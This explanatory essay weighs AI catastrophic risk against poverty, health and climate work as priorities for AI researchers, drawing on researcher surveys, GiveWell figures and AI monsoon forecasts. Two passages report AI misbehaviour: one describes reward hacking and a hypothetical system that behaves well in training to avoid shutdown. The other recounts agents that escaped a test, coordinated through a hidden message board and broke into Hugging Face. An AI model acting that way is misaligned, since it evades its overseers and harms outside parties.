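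AI Impacts also gave respondents a list of scenarios for the next 30 years and asked how much concern each deserved. Eighty-three percent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77 percent said the same about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Authoritarian control, growing inequality, and dangerous groups gaining powerful tools such as engineered viruses each drew this level of concern from between 69 and 72 percent of respondents. Forty-six percent said the same about powerful AI with badly set goals.

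Two teams with opposed views of how to question researchers found roughly the same order of worries, with harm that people do with AI ranked above AI that escapes human control. This order is probably the most reliable finding from these surveys. The big difference is in the levels of concern, because researchers could rate every item on the AI Impacts list as serious but could write only one answer in the UCL survey.

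*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer over several rounds and normally see the group's earlier results before revising their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts judged 24 risks. They gave 18 of them a more than 10 percent chance each of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 if AI development carries on as usual. With practical safeguards in place, they still put five risks above 10 percent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

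These probabilities look far higher than those from AI Impacts, but this study defined catastrophe much more broadly. More than a million deaths would count, as would a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which a single severe hurricane can cause. An expert could expect several such events by 2030 and still consider extinction very unlikely.

### The dispute over the extinction question

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 survey after reading its questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argued that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence. For some questions, respondents had to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that outperforms people at every task, which many researchers doubt. He also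 thought that most respondents don't analyse the risks carefully before answering, and that funders should pay for research into each risk and benefit instead.

Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the survey and later regretted it, because the questions never specified how AI would cause extinction. He told Scientific American that such vague ideas draw attention away from more urgent problems. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that the organisers had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Some critics also pointed to AI Impacts' funding from effective altruist organisations that have supported campaigns about existential risk.

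Grace's reply is mainly about who answered the survey. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk, so worried researchers had no obvious reason to respond more often than others. About 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few sceptics could have dropped out on seeing the word "extinction". Half of the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey first mentioned extinction.

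Her best evidence comes from people with little interest in the subject. AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Those who answered "a little" or "very little" gave the same median, 5 percent, as everyone else. Only about 10 percent of respondents called the subject a particular interest. An influx of people already worried about AI therefore can't explain the result.

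Dietterich's point about assumptions is weaker for the extinction figure than for some of the others, because none of the three main wordings required respondents to assume that anyone will build a machine better than people at everything. His doubts about how well researchers can forecast are harder to answer, and Grace largely shares them. She says there is little reason to think the forecasts highly reliable, and that respondents contradict themselves when the wording changes. Portfolio describes a striking example from the December 2024 round, in which respondents gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation.

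Estimates of small probabilities can also depend on how the question is asked. Grace cites a 2023 experiment in which people first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk fell by nearly six orders of magnitude, which would turn 5 percent into about one in 20 million. Grace doubts that this undermines her results, because someone who believed the chance was tiny would more naturally enter 0 or 1 percent than 5. She also notes that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. Her defence is reasonable, but many people may still have no settled number in mind.

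O'Donovan and colleagues similarly object that asking researchers for a probability treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. AI Impacts replies that UCL had a lower response rate, apparently dropped a fifth of its completed surveys, and reported no attempt to measure whether the people who answered differed from those who didn't. AI Impacts did compare the two groups in 2023 and found, for example, that women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad.

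AI Impacts has the stronger case on sampling, although its response rate fell to 10 percent in the next round. The surveys are good evidence that most AI researchers don't dismiss the possibility of something like extinction. But a better sample only gives a better picture of what researchers believe, so even a well-sampled survey is poor evidence of how likely such an outcome is.

### How one researcher could give all three answers

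Suppose Maya trains models to read X-rays. She thinks there is a 90 percent chance that AI-generated false information will distort an election in her country within ten years. She puts the chance of extinction or something similar at 5 percent over the next century, or about half a percent per decade if the risk is spread evenly.

A hypothetical researcher worries most about fake news but also puts the chance of extinction from AI at 5 percent. In UCL's survey, her answer about her greatest worry is counted under misinformation, and the table doesn't show her extinction estimate. AI Impacts asks for that estimate, so she is counted in its headline figure. It also asks whether safety research should get more priority, and she answers "more" because she believes it makes up 2 percent of AI research and would prefer 4. Her reason could be the risk of extinction, unreliable models misreading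 X-rays, or both.

Maya's answers are consistent, but a 5 percent chance of losing 8 billion people means 400 million expected deaths, far more than a distorted election could cause. If she took her number literally and weighed those deaths in the usual way, extinction should probably be her top priority, even if other risks come to mind first. She may regard the 5 percent as a loose guess, or she may mostly have in mind outcomes short of extinction, which the question also covers. Grace concedes that the survey can't separate the two, and that some respondents mentioned other disasters in their comments. The weight that 5 percent should carry in a choice of career depends on which explanation is right.

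### Specialists and people who speak out

Some of the disagreement may reflect how well researchers know the arguments. In a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as keeping themselves running. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

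That could mean that learning the arguments makes people more worried, or equally that people who find the subject implausible don't read about it. In the AI Impacts data, respondents who had thought a great deal about advanced AI gave only somewhat higher estimates than those who had hardly considered it, which suggests a modest effect at most.

People who work on AI safety give much higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a median chance of 25 percent, and a mean of 34 percent, for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. They have probably studied the question more than almost anyone, but they also chose their careers because they thought the danger was large, and the organisers chose whom to invite.

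The organisers also asked how the field should allocate its resources. One critic complained that they had invited people partly because they agreed with a cluster of ideas, and had then given them a reading list. Several memos on the list promoted work on the danger of humans using AI to seize power. If the critic is right, any support for that work would partly reflect the reading list. The critic guessed that the invited group represented about 30 percent of thinking on AI safety. A vote on how to divide money among safety projects also can't show whether the money would do more good in a vaccination programme.

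The July 2026 staff letter "Pacing the Frontier" has a similar limitation because its signatories selected themselves. Such a letter can show that some people inside the industry are willing to attach their names to a concern, perhaps at some risk to themselves, but not what share of their colleagues agree. Individual warnings don't show this either. For example, Insider.gr's Greek version of a *Bloomberg* article reports that the head of a safety research team at Anthropic publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent.

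Selected groups of experts don't always agree. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI was to cause extinction, or a comparable and permanent loss of control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg put the chance at 60 to 80 percent. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence very weak. A third group, which a median would leave out, said that nobody knows enough to give an estimate.

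### How old the answers are

Most of this evidence predates the AI systems of 2026. UCL's respondents answered before September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Nearly all the surveys also came before July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test without the knowledge of the researchers running it.

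The main exception is a small survey by the technology publication Cybernews, which questioned 103 published AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that almost four in ten wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. About 26 percent thought that AI could already improve itself with little human help. Thirty percent found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33 percent somewhat plausible. Even so, 48.5 percent expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and most saw the main dangers in how people would use it.

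*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This is probably the same survey, with those who wanted a complete stop included in the figure.

| Survey | Answers analysed | When researchers answered | Age in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
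| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | 2,778 | 2023 | About 3 years |
| UCL (O’Donovan and colleagues) | 4,260 | June–July 2024 | 28 months |
| Pew's AI experts | 1,013 | 2024 | About 2 years |
| AI Impacts' latest round (Portfolio) | 1,580 | December 2024 | 23 months |
| Loakman and Lin | 76 practitioners | 2025 | 1 to 2 years |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | 272 | Late 2025 | About 1 year |
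| Safety summit | 59 | February 2026 | 9 months |
| Cybernews (Playtech) | 103 | October 2026 | 1 month |

The larger surveys are older. Cybernews had 103 respondents, and even a perfectly random sample of that size would have a margin of error of almost 10 points. Its result therefore can't show that support for a slowdown has grown since December 2024, when 34 percent chose a slower pace. The questions also differed.

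Researchers' estimates of extinction risk have not risen consistently as AI has become more capable. Between 2016 and 2023, respondents to the AI Impacts surveys moved their forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task from 2061 to 2047, but their median chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5 percent. The figure on the general question rose only in the December 2024 round, when the forecast moved to 2042.

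Forecasts of timing go out of date faster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a spring 2026 survey in which the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success by 2030. Superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting events, expected this by 2028. If the superforecasters are right, AI experts may be too slow to update, and a 2024 survey would understate how soon researchers should expect difficult problems.

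### No comparison with poverty or climate change

None of these surveys appears to have asked researchers to rank AI risk against poverty, disease or climate change. The Delphi panel compared risks from AI with one another, and its "environmental harm" meant damage that AI would do. The 72 percent who wanted more safety research wanted it prioritised more than it was at the time. AI Impacts didn't ask them what should get less priority, so a respondent could have wanted more malaria research as well.

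UCL's question about government funding for AI comes closest. Researchers clearly preferred healthcare and education, and were much less keen on military uses. That suggests they support applying AI for social benefit. But every option was a kind of AI research, so the results can't show whether they would put a new diagnostic model ahead of bed nets, or either ahead of safety testing.

Even a survey that asked AI researchers to rank AI safety against poverty, health and climate would be of limited use. AI researchers know more than most people about how models fail, which helps them judge how large AI risk is and whether more safety work would reduce it. Few of them know as much about malaria control or power grids, and ranking the causes requires both kinds of knowledge.

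## The case for moving researchers to poverty, health and climate

People who favor moving skilled researchers out of AI argue that people are dying now of causes that doctors and governments know how to reduce, and that researchers can measure how much good the remedies do. The danger from advanced AI, they say, is uncertain, and people who work on it get little feedback on whether they are succeeding. They conclude that skilled people should go where they can show that they do good.

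Few people argue for every part of this case. GiveWell, a non-profit that looks for the most cost-effective charities, provides much of the evidence on measurement, but it advises donors rather than AI researchers choosing where to work. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have raised the best-known doubts about superintelligence, but they work on AI themselves. Andrew Ng comes closest to arguing that researchers should move, although he would rather see people apply AI to other problems than leave the field.

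### Deaths from causes people know how to reduce

Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, most of them children under five in sub-Saharan Africa, according to GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*. Many good studies have found that bed nets and preventive medicine save lives. Most of the children who still die live in places where neither has enough funding.

Foreign aid operates on a much larger scale. In *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions* (2025), published in *The Lancet*, Cavalcanti, de Oliveira Ferreira de Sales and colleagues estimated that funding from the US Agency for International Development (USAID) prevented 91.8 million deaths between 2001 and 2021, about a third of them among children under five. Unless the US government reverses the steep cuts it made in the first half of 2025, they expect about 14 million additional deaths by 2030 (uncertainty interval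 8.5 to 19.7 million), including 4.5 million young children.

A later study in *The Lancet Global Health* covered cuts by all donors, including Britain, Germany and France. CIDRAP's *Global aid cuts could lead to 23 million deaths by 2030* reports that the study projected 9.4 million deaths on current trends and 22.6 million if the cuts become severe. i-Base's headline, *US funding cuts set to drive 23 million excess deaths*, overstates the finding by presenting the severe scenario as the expected one and attributing all the deaths to US cuts.

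Oddly, the projected death toll from cuts by every donor is lower than the toll from cuts by one. The two studies evidently used different assumptions about how deep the cuts will go, and ISGlobal, the institute that presented the first study, says the outcome could vary with how governments respond. Both projections also depend on past associations between aid and mortality, and countries that received more aid may have differed in other ways that the models did not account for. Still, even the lowest of these figures is in the millions.

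Estimates for climate change are harder to compare, because death certificates don't list it as a cause. The World Health Organization expects about 250,000 additional deaths a year between 2030 and 2050 from undernutrition, malaria, diarrhoea and heat stress. That estimate excludes deaths from other effects of climate change, such as war and economic collapse. The Lancet Countdown, an annual review of climate and health, reported in 2025 that heat killed an average of 546,000 people a year between 2012 and 2021, but many of them would have died without any warming. Vicedo-Cabrera and colleagues (2021), in *The burden of heat-related mortality attributable to recent human-induced climate change*, attributed 37 percent of warm-season heat deaths in 43 countries to human-caused warming. If that share held worldwide, warming would cause roughly 200,000 heat deaths a year, about a third of the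 toll from malaria. Unlike malaria's toll, that number will probably grow as the planet warms.

### What it costs to save a life

GiveWell estimates how much a charity must spend to prevent one death. The table gives its average estimates for grants made from 2022 to 2024, last updated in November 2025 (GiveWell, 2021).

| Programme | Cost of delivery | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $2 per child | $3,500 |
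| Preventive malaria medicine | $7 per child per season | $4,000 |
| Cash incentives for vaccination | $146 per additional infant vaccinated | $4,500 |
| Malaria nets | $6 per net | $5,500 |

The last column is so much higher than the middle one because most children who receive a net or a pill would have survived anyway. GiveWell (2024) explains the arithmetic with a grant for malaria medicine in Nigeria, where it estimated that $3,000 would save one life:

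1. A monthly course of medicine costs about $1.37, so $3,000 pays for 2,189 courses.
2. Children need 4.4 courses on average to get through the malaria season, so the money protects 498 of them.
3. Without the medicine, malaria would kill about 4.1 people a year among these children and the older children around them, who also benefit because the disease spreads less.
4. About 70 percent of malaria deaths happen during the season, which leaves 2.9 that the medicine could prevent.
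5. Studies suggest that the medicine prevents 46 percent of those, or 1.3 deaths.
6. Other funders respond to the donation by moving some of their own money elsewhere, which brings the total down to 1.0.

Nobody counts saved lives directly, so GiveWell infers them from trials, death rates and a judgement about other donors. Its estimates vary a lot by place. In March 2024, it estimated that malaria medicine cost around $3,500 per life saved in Borno, Nigeria, but $6,500 in Togo.

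GiveWell calls its own numbers "extremely rough", and its staff have looked for mistakes in them. One possible large mistake is the assumption, in its model for malaria medicine, that the programme saves different children each year. The medicine might instead save the same frail child every year from age one to five, in which case five years of medicine would save one life, where the model counts five. In GiveWell's *Are our Top Charities saving the same lives each year?*, this worst case cuts the number of lives saved by 80 percent. GiveWell's *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* adds that it may have overestimated the value of vitamin A supplements by about 20 percent, because it did not account for an antibiotic that some of the same children receive.

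Even with an error of 80 percent, malaria medicine would cost about $20,000 per life saved, far less than rich countries routinely spend to prevent a death. The claim that this work does a lot of good for the money is therefore more reliable than any individual figure.

GiveWell expects to make over $1 billion in grants in 2026, up from $418 million in 2025. Its largest grant, $276 million for mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, should prevent about 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100. Much of the growth comes from Coefficient Giving, which raised its 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion and described the increase as a one-off surge.

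GiveWell's figures, however, are for donations, which an AI engineer can make without changing jobs. If she gave $40,000 a year to malaria medicine programs, she could save about ten lives a year at their average cost per life saved. The argument for moving her also requires that these fields lack people with her skills, which the figures don't measure.

### Doubts about advanced AI

In 2015, Andrew Ng compared fear of killer robots to fear of overpopulation on Mars. His point was mainly about timing. Mars might one day be crowded, but nobody could do useful work on that problem before anyone had set foot there. After the May 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, he wrote that he couldn't see how AI posed such a risk. He named pandemics and climate change as threats to large parts of humanity, said that AI would be a key part of the solution, and concluded that people who want humanity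 to survive should make AI go faster. The Mars comparison is now weaker than the rest of his view, because researchers can now study AI systems that deceive people or break out of tests.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a more careful sceptical argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay. By "normal" they mean that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity and the internet did, and that people and existing institutions can stay in control of it.

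The argument depends on separating three stages. Scientists invent a method, companies turn it into products, and then people and organisations slowly change how they work to use them. Narayanan stresses the gap between the first two in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference. A test of what a model can do doesn't show whether a product built on it is useful. A hospital may take years to adopt a diagnostic model that has already passed its tests, because the hospital has to train staff, change its records and work out who is liable for mistakes. If every industry is like this, society will have time to notice dangers and correct them. Narayanan and Kapoor also think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent.

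Their claim is about the pace of adoption, so one disappointing or impressive model does little to support or refute it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they themselves found it strange that interest in their essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people.

In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) object that writers who predict artificial general intelligence often treat it less as a technology than as a kind of alchemy that will dissolve human institutions.

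The main reply is that slow adoption won't protect us. Scott Alexander, a blogger who worked with the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argued in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that AI companies can use their models to speed up their own research. This doesn't depend on adoption elsewhere, so very capable systems could appear inside a few companies before the rest of the economy has adjusted. He also argued that people already use chatbots for medical, legal and government work without waiting for institutions to approve. The essay *AI is not normal technology* (2026) makes many of the same points with another year of evidence. It suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true.

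The main question is whether AI research itself has the same bottlenecks as the rest of the economy. Slow adoption in hospitals is weak evidence of how quickly a company that builds AI will adopt it, since the company can use a new system the same day. Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger case about the economic effects of AI than about the behaviour of systems that are never released.

Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that researchers should leave AI. In their essay, they recommend making society more resilient to catastrophes and reducing uncertainty about AI, and both would require skilled people. According to the legal review Jotwell, their argument also doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as misinformation and job loss.

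One argument for moving researchers is that AI safety work gives them little feedback on whether they have reduced the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a safety researcher lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe this century from 5 to 4.9 percent. If the catastrophe never happens, she won't know whether she helped, and if it does, she will seem to have failed. A malaria charity that chooses an ineffective programme can find out from a trial and stop. Some safety research does have feedback, since a researcher can check whether a test catches a model trained to deceive, but she can't check how much that test reduces the risk of catastrophe.

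### What machine-learning researchers could do about climate change

In 2019 David Rolnick and 21 colleagues published *Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning*, a long list of problems that people with technical skills could work on. It covers 13 areas, including electricity grids, transport, buildings, farming, climate prediction and finance. A grid operator, for example, has to match supply to demand at every moment, and better forecasts of sun and wind let it keep fewer fossil-fuel plants running in reserve. Other projects include finding new battery materials and detecting methane leaks from satellite images. The paper labels some problems as especially well suited to machine learning and warns that others may take a long time or have uncertain effects. It presents machine learning as only one part of the solution.

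Ng, Yoshua Bengio and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all helped write the paper. Bengio and Hassabis also signed the extinction statement four years later, so they evidently saw no contradiction in supporting both.

In *Application-Driven Innovation in Machine Learning* (2024), Rolnick and another group of colleagues later argued that so few researchers take up such problems because of how the field rewards people. Reviewers at the main conferences tend to favour methods that improve results on standard benchmarks, and they often dismiss work on a real problem as a mere application. But real problems come with missing data, physical laws and users who need to know how far to trust an answer, and these difficulties can lead to new methods. By this argument, a researcher who moves to climate or health can still do original work.

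### Monsoon forecasts for 38 million farmers

One of the best-documented examples comes from India, where farmers have to guess when the summer rains will begin. Seeds planted after an early shower can die if a dry spell follows. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent about 38 million farmers in 13 states weekly text messages giving the probability that continuous rain would begin in each of the next few weeks.

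Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, describe how they built the forecasts. They started from what a farmer already knows. At about 18 degrees north, the historical record gives a 9 percent chance that the rains will begin in the week after 26 June. But a farmer who has seen no rains by then can rule out all the earlier dates. The team's statistical model does the same, and its estimate rises to 42 percent:

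**Chance of onset next week, given none so far = chance of onset next week ÷ chance of no onset so far**

The two percentages imply that the rains haven't come by 26 June in roughly a fifth of years, since 0.09 ÷ 0.42 is about 0.21. A forecast that is no more accurate than this estimate doesn't help a farmer who trusts it, and could leave him worse off.

The team then added rainfall predictions from two AI weather models, Google's NeuralGCM and the European weather centre's AIFS. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) explains that the team chose these models by testing how well several predicted the start of the rains. More than a week ahead, forecasts from the AI models alone weren't good enough to send out. The team only counts the rains as started if no long dry spell follows within 30 days, so a forecast one month ahead would need to predict rainfall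 two months ahead, which current AI models can't do. The combined model avoids this problem by giving a predicted wet spell more weight at times of year when the rains usually last. It combines the predictions using a form of logistic regression, a standard statistical technique.

For the years 2000 to 2024, the combined forecasts had about 15 percent less error than the farmer's-knowledge model when predicting one week ahead. The advantage shrank for predictions further ahead but lasted up to four weeks. It was smaller in an earlier test period, 1965 to 1978, when weather data were poorer.

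The 2025 monsoon was hard to forecast. It reached mainland India on 24 May, eight days early, then stalled for more than two weeks from 29 May. The forecasts predicted the pause and had about 20 percent less error than the historical record alone. That comparison somewhat overstates their skill, because the historical record does badly in any unusual year. In seven of the 28 areas that received forecasts, the rains had begun, by the team's definition, before the first message went out. Five more areas got a message one to three days late. The team left these forecasts out of its evaluation.

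Accurate forecasts only help if farmers act on them. Press Information Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transforming Indian Agriculture* (2026), a government publication, reports that 31 to 52 percent of farmers surveyed in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar changed their planting decisions, mostly how they prepared land, when they sowed and which crops they chose. According to IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods*, the government surveyed the farmers by telephone from its own call centres. Farmers may have told the caller what they thought the government wanted to hear, and the published results do not compare them with farmers who got no messages.

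Earlier research gives better evidence that farmers respond to forecasts. Precision Development's *Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts* describes farmers who cultivated less land when a forecast warned of a short season. Aitken and colleagues defend measuring decisions instead of harvests. A cautious farmer may buy drought-resistant seeds that yield less in a good year, but the smaller harvest wouldn't mean the forecast had harmed him. They have a point, but measuring only decisions means nobody knows how much income the 2025 forecasts added, let alone how many lives they saved, so the evidence falls short of GiveWell's standards even though it is good by those of applied AI.

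AI forecasting in India lasted beyond one season. In May 2026 India's weather service launched its own AI-assisted forecasts for 3,196 local districts, known as blocks, according to Business Standard's *IMD launches two AI-enabled monsoon forecast models for first time in India*.

### AI's own electricity use

The AI industry uses a lot of electricity, which gives people who put climate first another reason to be wary of it. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's electricity. It expected this to more than double to about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, just under 3 percent of the total. These figures cover all data centres, including those that store photographs and stream films, but AI is the main reason for the expected growth. The forecast dates from April 2025 and may already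 be too low or too high.

Three percent of electricity is a modest share of the climate problem, though it can matter a great deal in a region whose grid is short of clean power. The IEA also estimated that existing uses of AI, if industry adopted them widely, could cut energy-related emissions by about 5 percent in 2035, which is more than data centres would add. It saw no sign that industry was on course to adopt them that widely.

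AI's electricity use depends on the kind of AI. Outlook Business' *How AI Could Make India’s Monsoon Forecasts Faster and More Accurate* reports that an AI weather model can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics chip, while a conventional model needs thousands of hours of processor time. An engineer who leaves a chatbot company to forecast monsoons might therefore help the climate a little, both by no longer working on chatbots and by producing forecasts with less electricity, provided the company doesn't replace her.

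### Whether health or climate should come first

In October 2025 Bill Gates, who has given billions to both health and climate work, exposed a division among people who favour moving researchers to these causes. His memo *Three Tough Truths About Climate*, published shortly before the United Nations climate summit in Brazil, argued that climate change is serious but won't end civilisation. He wanted governments to judge their success by human welfare more than by temperature, and he called health and prosperity the best defence against a warmer world. He cited University of Chicago research in which projected climate deaths fell by more than half after accounting for economic growth in poor countries. He told reporters that he would accept another tenth of a degree of warming in exchange for the end of malaria.

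Michael Mann, a climate scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, replied that Gates had it backwards, because no threat to developing countries is greater than the climate crisis. Jeffrey Sachs, a Columbia University economist who has worked on poverty for decades, called Gates's memo confusing and saw no reason to set reducing poverty against fighting climate change, since the world can afford both.

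Sachs may be right about what the world can afford, but each researcher still has to choose what to work on. The reasons for choosing malaria over AI safety also apply to choosing malaria over much climate work. Keeping a tonne of carbon dioxide out of the air this year will prevent a little harm to people all over the world for centuries, but no trial will identify any of them. Someone who rejects AI safety because its benefits are distant and hard to measure would have to apply the same test to research on new battery materials. Climate researchers can answer that physics gives them a well-tested account of how emissions cause warming, while people who study AI catastrophe don't yet have a comparable theory. That argument depends on confidence in a theory rather than on feedback from results.

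## The case for giving AI risk priority

People who put AI risk first rarely deny that bed nets save lives. They argue that an AI catastrophe would do so much harm that even a small, uncertain reduction in its probability could be worth more than a reliable benefit elsewhere. The argument has five premises:

1. An AI catastrophe would harm everyone, including the poor.
2. Its probability is not negligible.
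3. Few people work on preventing it.
4. There may be little time left to act.
5. Work done now can lower the probability.

The premises depend on one another, like the factors in the formula for comparing causes. If nothing anyone does now can lower the probability of a catastrophe, for example, its size is no reason to change jobs.

### Whom a catastrophe would harm

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. An event that large would almost certainly kill many poor people. Poor countries could also suffer from a disaster that began elsewhere. For example, smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war might ruin harvests in countries that took no part, although some scientists doubt the effect would be so severe.

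*Whose Safety?*, which Silva (2026) wrote with Serena Oduro, objects that people in AI safety define catastrophe in a way that leaves out harm to Black people. Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. Eleven percent of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers. Similarly, AI companies' safety policies set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but most set none for discrimination.

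Silva's method partly explains these numbers. It put each paper in one main category and included discrimination under ethics, so a paper mainly about racial harm would rarely have counted as safety. A technique that keeps an AI system under control also protects people whether or not its inventors mention them. The objection is stronger for disasters short of extinction, which would kill some people and not others, because choosing which of those disasters to prepare for also means choosing, to some extent, whom to protect.

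### How likely a catastrophe is

The philosopher Toby Ord put the existential risk from AI over the next century at 10 percent. He multiplied a 50 percent chance that someone builds human-level AI by a 20 percent chance that it then leads to catastrophe. Joseph Carlsmith, another philosopher, put the risk at more than 10 percent by 2070. Shulman and Thornley cite both estimates, which match or exceed the median AI researcher's estimate of 5 or 10 percent.

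They also describe how it could happen. Developers train an AI system by rewarding the behaviour they want, but the reward never captures exactly what they mean. One system learned to pause Tetris forever to avoid losing. Another, trained to reach a coin at the right-hand end of a game level, kept heading right after researchers moved the coin. Such mistakes are harmless in a game, but a far more capable system might learn that it can't achieve its goal if someone switches it off, and so behave well in training until people can no longer stop it. Companies racing each other have little time to check for this, and the company that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to release its system first.

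Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, breaks the risk into steps so that people can see where they disagree:

**Risk = P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × [1 − P(D)]**

Roughly, A is that a sufficiently powerful AI exists. B and C are two ways it could become dangerous, one of which is developing goals of its own, such as a strong drive to preserve itself. D is that existing defences are enough to protect us. Suppose A and D each have a probability of 50 percent, and B and C 10 percent each. The chance of at least one of B and C is then 19 percent, and the overall risk is 4.75 percent. Someone who accepts the other numbers but is 99 percent sure of D gets about 0.1 percent. Much of the dispute with Narayanan and Kapoor, who think existing institutions can keep AI under control, is about D.

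These numbers are all judgements, which is an obvious weakness. No AI catastrophe has ever happened, so nobody can calculate how often they occur. Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative of those they use, but they argue that the estimates don't have to be accurate, because a risk above some low value is often sufficient. That is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks the risk is 1 percent rather than 10, but it won't persuade someone like Andrew Ng, who can't see how AI could cause extinction at all.

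### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, the agents coordinated through a hidden message board. OpenAI brought in two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, and three of their researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. There were other cases that year. The non-profit LawZero (2026) referred to recent incidents of AI systems crossing safety boundaries when it announced new funding in September.

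People who put AI risk first saw the breach as confirming part of what they had predicted. The agents worked together and used unauthorised means without the testers' knowledge. Researchers can now cite the breach rather than relying on examples from Tetris.

Sceptics can read the same events differently. Human criminals often break into companies, and people don't treat those break-ins as a threat to human survival. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test scored them, which is a much narrower aim than taking over the world. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, society learns to live with a new technology through events like these, in which a company's containment fails, outsiders investigate, and the company builds better containment.

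The breach is strong evidence that a leading developer can lose control of its current systems. It is much weaker evidence about whether a future system could do permanent harm, because it ended well short of a catastrophe. It should probably raise a sceptic's estimate of B or C in Bengio's formula more than it lowers their confidence in D.

### How many people work on AI safety

In September 2025, AI safety organisations had the equivalent of about 600 people working full-time on technical research and 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, according to one researcher's count. The same researcher had estimated 400 in total in 2022. The UCL team drew its sample from 165,226 people who had written AI papers, or about 150 for every person in the 2025 count. The comparison is rough, since many of those people were students or wrote a single paper.

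The count also has errors in both directions. It misses safety work that goes by another name, and it appears to omit many Chinese groups. One research centre said it had about 18 technical staff, but the count listed 10. But the count also lists one organisation twice and includes all 25 staff of an institute where perhaps a quarter work on the risks of advanced AI. The true number is probably higher than 1,100, but it would have to be many times higher to change the comparison much.

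Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found 9,634 people whose relevant papers at 12 conferences since 2020 were all about safety. Only 1,233 of them had written more than one, so many people evidently try the subject once and far fewer keep working on it.

| Measure | Number | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff, technical safety work | About 600 | September 2025 |
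| Full-time staff, non-technical safety work | About 500 | September 2025 |
| Authors of safety papers only (Roytburg and Miller) | 9,634 | 2020–2025 |
| Those with two or more papers (Roytburg and Miller) | 1,233 | 2020–2025 |
| Authors of AI papers in UCL's sample | 165,226 | January 2020–February 2024 |

AI companies also appear to employ few people focused on safety. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated how the companies are staffed and concluded that the people focused on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight.

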